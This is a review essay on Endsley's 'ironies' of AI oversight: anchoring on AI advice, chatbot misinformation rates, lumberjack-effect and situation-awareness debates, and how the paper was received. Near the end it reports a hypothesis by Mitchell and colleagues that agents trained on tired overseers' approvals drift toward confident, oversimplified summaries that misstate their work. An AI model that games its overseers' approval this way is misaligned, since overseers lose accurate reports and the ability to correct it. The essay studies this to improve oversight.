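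*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) suggests how large this effect might be in practice. AI models flagged possible problems in AI-generated video ads, and human reviewers decided whether to accept each finding. The reviewers accepted 75% of the findings about how the ads showed the product, but only 46% of such findings matched the labels people gave without seeing the AI's findings. The study had only five reviewers, and anchoring may not explain the whole gap, because the AI may also have pointed out real faults that people miss unaided. When two reviewers worked without the AI's findings, one marked far fewer scenes than the other. With the findings visible, that reviewer marked nearly as many scenes as colleagues did.

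In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a much larger randomized experiment, 2,784 people checked suggested carbon dioxide figures against tables in company reports. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. Some participants only had to mark an error, while others also had to supply the correct figure. Those who had to supply the figure were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, and a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Participants who had expressed skepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught errors more reliably than those who favored it. Because everyone saw suggestions, the experiment did not measure how much the suggestions themselves swayed people. It does show that people sometimes accept a wrong answer because rejecting it is more work, a problem that differs from anchoring and has a different remedy.

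Looking things up may not make people's judgment independent of the AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4, told them it was usually but not always right, and let them research the answers online. Afterwards, participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias could explain this result, but so could searches that found nothing to contradict the wrong answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models' mistakes may be harder to find by searching.

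Endsley's remedy for Irony 4, exposing the system's biases, does little about anchoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists measures aimed at the reviewer. Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the AI's, or see a range instead of a single figure. They can also give written reasons whether they agree or disagree, and someone else can audit a sample of the cases in which they agreed. The result from Beck and colleagues gives good support for asking reviewers to explain both, since people will tend to agree if only disagreement takes effort. Recording a judgment first should make the check more independent, but the reviewer then does the whole task, which loses much of the time the AI was meant to save.

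Recchia and colleagues tested another measure, in which participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before discussing the question with it. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. Making people doubt an AI's answers more can also make them doubt the correct ones, so whether such a measure is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious it is to accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

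### What fluent prose leaves out

Irony 5 is that the more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is for people to tell how far to trust it. People normally judge information by cues such as its source, how recent it is, whether other data conflict with it, and how noisy or ambiguous it is. A good display keeps these cues visible, as when a weather map shows the time of each station's last report and leaves a gap where a station hasn't reported. A written forecast may merge an old reading, a new one and a guess into one smooth sentence. An AI's answer may combine many sources in the same way, so that some parts are accurate and others are not, with nothing to show which are which.

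In 2023 Endsley could point to a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics of known misinformation. That figure no longer describes current chatbots. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to chatbots declining fewer questions and being able to search the web, changes that also made them more useful. The rate was a little over 28% in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January 2026.

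The tests used chatbots and claims that differ too much to show a single trend. A later test by NPR and NewsGuard, reported by Huo (2026) in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, was more favorable. It used falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

All of these tests measure how often chatbots are wrong, whereas Irony 5 is about whether readers can tell. Another NewsGuard audit comes closer to testing this. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 election answers from seven chatbots cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local news outlet. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. Readers could see the source's name, but most would not know from the name alone how far to trust it.

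Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn how far to trust a chatbot. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, it was always right (helpful), right half the time, or always wrong (unhelpful) in the first four conversations. The fifth tested how much participants still relied on it. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

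One of the four experiments also compared conversation with a bare hint that stated which answer was correct. Conversation was substantially more persuasive, as one would expect from Irony 5. But the effect of a good track record on trust did not differ significantly between conversation and hints. Natural language seems to have made people more trusting in general, without making them noticeably worse at learning which adviser to trust. Fluency alone may not explain the greater effect of the conversations, since they also contained arguments. People had also done no better than chance on the questions beforehand, so they had little knowledge to check the model against.

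Even if the missing cues are restored, people can misread them. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgments followed an AI's expressed confidence, even after the AI was gone. Stated confidence therefore produces calibrated trust (trust that matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand) only if the AI's confidence is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Arguments were not a dependable guide either in experiments by Jones and colleagues, where the model was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood only among participants who had been very confident in their first answer.

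For Irony 5, Endsley mainly recommends that AI systems identify themselves as bots and that everything they produce carry a label saying it came from an AI and naming its sources. She also discourages words such as "intelligent" and "autonomous", which encourage people to expect too much. Telling people they are dealing with an AI seems fair, but it may not make them more careful. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck in which simply knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to over-rely on it in risky decisions. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, although the models' arguments may simply have been better. Labels that describe the source, for example as a partisan site, look more promising than labels that only say "AI".

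Feedback on whether the AI was right has better experimental support than any of these labels. Endsley names limited feedback as one reason people misjudge their awareness, but does not include better feedback among her remedies. Feedback is also hard to provide where oversight matters most. A doctor, for example, may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was correct. An organization could supply some feedback by mixing cases with known answers into the work, then showing reviewers which of the AI's errors they missed.

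## Whether the evidence supports the argument, and how the paper was received

Endsley's argument draws on two older claims from human-factors research: that more automation makes failures worse, and that situation awareness is a sound measure of what overseers lose. Irony 3 depends on these claims most, while Irony 1, that AI is still not very intelligent, doesn't depend on either. Researchers have challenged both claims, and Endsley has defended them.

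### Does more automation make failures worse?

The lumberjack effect is named after a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the harder they fall." Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, illustrate it with software that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. ("DOA" is the degree of automation, or how much of the work the machine does.) While the software works, surgeons with a more automated version should be faster, be more accurate and need less effort. If it fails, they should do worse than surgeons whose software did less for them.

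The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis in which Linda Onnasch, Wickens and others combined 18 experiments. Each experiment varied the degree of automation and measured people's situation awareness, their performance after an unexpected failure, or both. More automation went with better routine performance and a lighter workload, but lower awareness and worse performance after a failure.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study the operators of complex plants, doubt that this carries over to skilled work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. Most of the results Jamieson and Skraaning list for the four experiments are zeros, meaning no relation between the degree of automation and the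 outcome.

Those zeros are weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than they appear. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment, giving two conditions different ranks only if they differed by a statistically significant amount. Small experiments rarely produce significant differences, so they tend to score zero even when there is an effect. Endsley notes that one of the four experiments had six participants and another had three in each condition, and that in both the trend was in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts.

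Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight licensed crews worked through test procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant's control room, by hand and with three increasingly automated versions of a computer aid. In each scenario a valve stuck open. The crews' measured situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of the prediction. More automation did not worsen their handling of the fault or reduce their workload.

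In reply, Wickens and colleagues argued that this was not a proper test, partly because the valve failed while the computer aid kept working. A working aid could easily help people deal with a broken valve, whereas the lumberjack effect is about people losing the help they have come to depend on. Endsley largely sides with Wickens but disagrees on this point, and considers the valve fault representative of many real automation failures.

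Their other objections are stronger. The awareness test asked crews how important various plant readings were, and a well-trained operator could answer that without knowing whether the valve was open. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it left half of the predicted trade-off untested. With only eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. A study this small could therefore fail to show that automation made crews noticeably worse at handling faults.

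Wickens and colleagues also wanted more weight given to the crews' own ratings, which did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Endsley agrees, which is awkward for her because Irony 3 depends on people being poor judges of their own awareness.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each objection and kept their conclusion. Endsley has since added that crews who had already met one stuck valve would have been expecting another, and that they had no competing task to distract them. She also argues that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that fail to find it cannot refute it. That is fair, but the factors she says can hide the effect (training, a good display, no competing tasks) could explain away almost any negative result. The theory would be easier to test if its supporters said beforehand where the effect should appear.

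The simulator study is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, but its faults are not evidence for the effect. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open for real work settings. This uncertainty may matter less for AI than for nuclear plants, because many people who check an AI's output have had little or no training in doing so, and are more like the students in the laboratory than licensed reactor operators. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis supports predictions about simple work.

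A bigger problem for Endsley's argument is that the 18 experiments varied how much of the task the machine did, while most of the ironies are about the machine becoming more intelligent. For example, a chatbot may improve greatly while its user still reads every answer. So even a well-established lumberjack effect would not show that a smarter system is harder to oversee when the division of work stays the same.

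"More automation" can also be hard to define outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation report on airlines that had based policies on a fixed ladder of automation levels. Several airlines dropped these policies because pilots switch features on and off independently, so the combinations don't form a ladder. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker described two well-known scales, one by Endsley and Kaber, and asked whether anyone there found the idea useful, but nobody did. An AI agent that may search freely but must ask before sending an email would be just as hard to place on one scale.

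### Is situation awareness a sound measure?

If overseers perform worse because they lose situation awareness, people who score higher on tests of awareness should perform better. They do, but estimates of the correlation differ. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, cite Endsley's meta-analysis of 243 studies, in which the average correlation between objective measures of awareness and performance was 0.46. de Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, prefer a 2022 meta-analysis by Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues, which put the correlation at 0.26. Awareness scores therefore account for about 21% of the variation in performance on Endsley's estimate and 7% on Bakdash's (the squares of the correlations).

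Part of the gap may come from which results each analysis counted. In 2020 Bakdash and colleagues published a critique that accused Endsley of "statistical significance filtering", or giving significant results too much influence. Such filtering would inflate an average. In a study of 20 people, a correlation has to be at least 0.44 to be significant by the usual standard. If the true correlation were 0.26 and an analysis included only the significant results from such studies, its average would be above 0.44. Filtering could therefore produce a figure like Endsley's, but this example doesn't show that it did.

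Endsley and Sasangohar object that Bakdash and colleagues ignored which kinds of awareness should affect which kinds of performance. For example, a pilot's knowledge of nearby traffic should help to avoid a collision, but there is little reason to expect it to save fuel. Including many unrelated pairs in the average would make awareness look less useful than it is. The objection is reasonable if researchers choose the relevant pairs before seeing the results, but choosing them afterwards would filter the results again.

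De Winter and Eisma take another finding from Bakdash's analysis that is more troublesome for Endsley than the 0.26. A single question about how aware people felt seemed to predict performance about as well as Endsley's more elaborate knowledge test. If so, people's feeling of awareness is more informative than Irony 3 implies. The single question may predict performance because people answer it after the task, when they already have some idea of how well they did.

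Noisy measures would also weaken the other evidence for Irony 3, the very poor correlation between people's ratings of their awareness and objective tests of it. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If the true correlation were 0.6 and each measure had a reliability of 0.5, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.3. Measurement error could therefore explain some of the apparent lack of self-knowledge.

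De Winter and Eisma add that even a solid correlation with performance would not prove that situation awareness is a distinct thing. They write that in studies of differences between people, self-ratings of almost any kind correlate with performance at 0.2 to 0.5. Researchers would still have to show that "low situation awareness" differs from, say, being distracted.

Most of Endsley's argument does not depend on the concept, however. The practical question is whether overseers catch errors, and researchers can directly count how many they catch, as Beck and colleagues did with the carbon dioxide figures. Irony 3 is the exception. This dispute damages it most because it is a claim about awareness itself.

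### Worse oversight can still mean fewer errors

A better system does not necessarily do more harm, even if Endsley is right on both points and people oversee it less well. The invented numbers below show why. Two systems each handle 10,000 cases, and people check every one.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 500 | 100 |
| Share that people catch | 80% | 40% |
| Errors that people catch | 400 | 40 |
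| Errors that get through | 100 | 60 |

Oversight is half as effective with system B, but fewer errors get through. Even if overseers caught none of system B's errors, no more would get through than with system A, because system B makes only 100.

System B would still do more harm in total if the errors it lets through were, on average, more than 1.67 times as harmful as system A's (100 ÷ 60). That is quite possible, because the easy mistakes may disappear first, leaving those that arise in unusual situations, and an agent that can delete files or move money can do more damage with one mistake than a chatbot can. Greater use could also cancel the gain. People tend to give a reliable system more work, and at 20,000 cases system B would let through 120 errors.

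So Endsley's conclusion that AI makes oversight harder may be correct without being a reason to prefer less capable AI. It is a better argument against relying on the overseer. A company that replaced system A with system B and assumed that its staff would still catch 80% of errors would expect 20 to get through, but 60 would. Endsley's remedies could stop at most 40 more errors here, by restoring the old catch rate. Whether the remedies are worth the expense depends on how much an error costs.

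### The charge that such warnings are routine

De Winter and Eisma (2024) criticize the whole field of human factors. They say that whenever a new technology arrives, researchers in the field cite decades of studies showing that automation has dangerous side effects, then ask for a grant to study the new technology too. They argue that industry ignores these warnings and that the warnings have mostly not come true. Their main example is Tesla, which went ahead with its driving software despite years of criticism, without, in their view, any sign of a significant rise in fatal accidents.

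Endsley and Sasangohar answer that this overlooks safety recalls and many documented crashes and deaths involving Teslas. They add that US law does not require carmakers to provide detailed accident data, so nobody can properly compare crash rates with Autopilot on and off in similar conditions. This is a good reply to the claim that the cars have proved safe, but without that comparison, the crash record cannot confirm the researchers' warnings either.

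Endsley and Sasangohar name Waymo as a counterexample to industry's indifference. Waymo skipped partial automation, in which a driver supervises the car, and worked on cars that need no driver. They attribute this choice to the human-factors problems of supervision, but give no source for Waymo's motive. If they are right, Waymo took the warning seriously but removed the supervising driver instead of following the usual advice to design better support for one. Endsley's first irony is that people will have to keep working alongside AI, and Waymo's cars suggest that this is not true of every task. Remote staff may still help a driverless car that has stopped, but they don't have to take over at speed.

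Endsley and Sasangohar also point to aviation, medical devices and nuclear power, where regulators have detailed human-factors guidance and require testing. De Winter and Eisma reply that contributing to rules is not the same as improving products. In the 2024 proceedings of a leading robotics conference, they found that 9% of the 134 papers had "human" in the title and that the authors seldom cited human-factors research. The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, since Endsley and Sasangohar concede that many academics still rely on laboratory studies of undergraduates, which may miss the problems of real users. Jamieson and Skraaning make a similar complaint about the lumberjack experiments.

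Neither of de Winter and Eisma's articles names *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, although the second lists "ironies of automation" among the 1990s topics they expect the field to keep discussing while AI overtakes it. Endsley's paper partly fits their description, since it argues that a new technology has inherited old problems. Its warning may be routine, but some of the newer experiments on AI advice support parts of it, especially its claims about how advice sways the people who check it.

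Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, criticize the field by applying Bainbridge's idea of irony to its own remedies. They argue that training, procedures and design all try to make people's behavior more uniform, even though systems often work only because people depart from the plan. This criticism applies only slightly to Endsley's reliance on training and design, because her remedies are meant to keep people able to step in when the machine's plan fails.

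### Who has used the paper

In the paper's most practical use, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, which regulates Norway's offshore industry, presented the five ironies to companies in its journal as five "paradoxes". The article sets no requirements, but it passes on Endsley's advice that managers hire people who can design for human users and appoint someone who understands the paradoxes and can get management's attention. Endsley limits the warning to high-risk uses of AI, since a bad film recommendation does little harm.

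Simkute and colleagues, who research generative AI, acknowledge that Endsley drew the parallel with Bainbridge before them, and apply it to productivity instead of safety. They report a study in which programmers using the AI assistant Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than those using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did. Checking the generated code seemed to take up the time saved in writing it. The tools studied are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how productive programmers are today.

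The 2026 framework for human oversight by Gaube, Onnasch and colleagues cites Endsley's 2023 work on the new challenges that AI poses for overseers and on the awareness people need when they take over from a system. Endsley usually describes one person watching one machine, but the framework adds a layer of overseers who look for patterns across many cases over days or weeks, and another who enforce rules and contracts. Someone who reviews a month of results doesn't need to regain awareness within seconds, so several of the ironies should matter less for that person. But this kind of oversight prevents only future harm, and the system's opacity remains a problem.

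The closest recent argument is by Mitchell and colleagues, who wrote in August 2026 that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite Bainbridge, and also Endsley's work from 1995, but not the 2023 paper. Both arguments grew out of the same research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Mitchell and colleagues also cite the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence of lost skill, but that study can't establish that skill was lost.

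Mitchell and colleagues do add a danger that is not among the five ironies. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, including whether users approve an agent's actions. Tired overseers approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training will favor confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make the next round of oversight worse. They present this loop as a possibility and do not test it. They suggest detecting it by tracking whether an agent's style changes as its overseers show signs of fatigue, and by comparing the agent's account of its work with the raw record of what it did.

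They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is convincing, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. It would take studies lasting months to find out whether people can adapt.

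Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing them must be able to spot anomalies, interpret outputs, guard against relying on them too much, and override them. These are largely the abilities that Endsley says AI erodes. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products.
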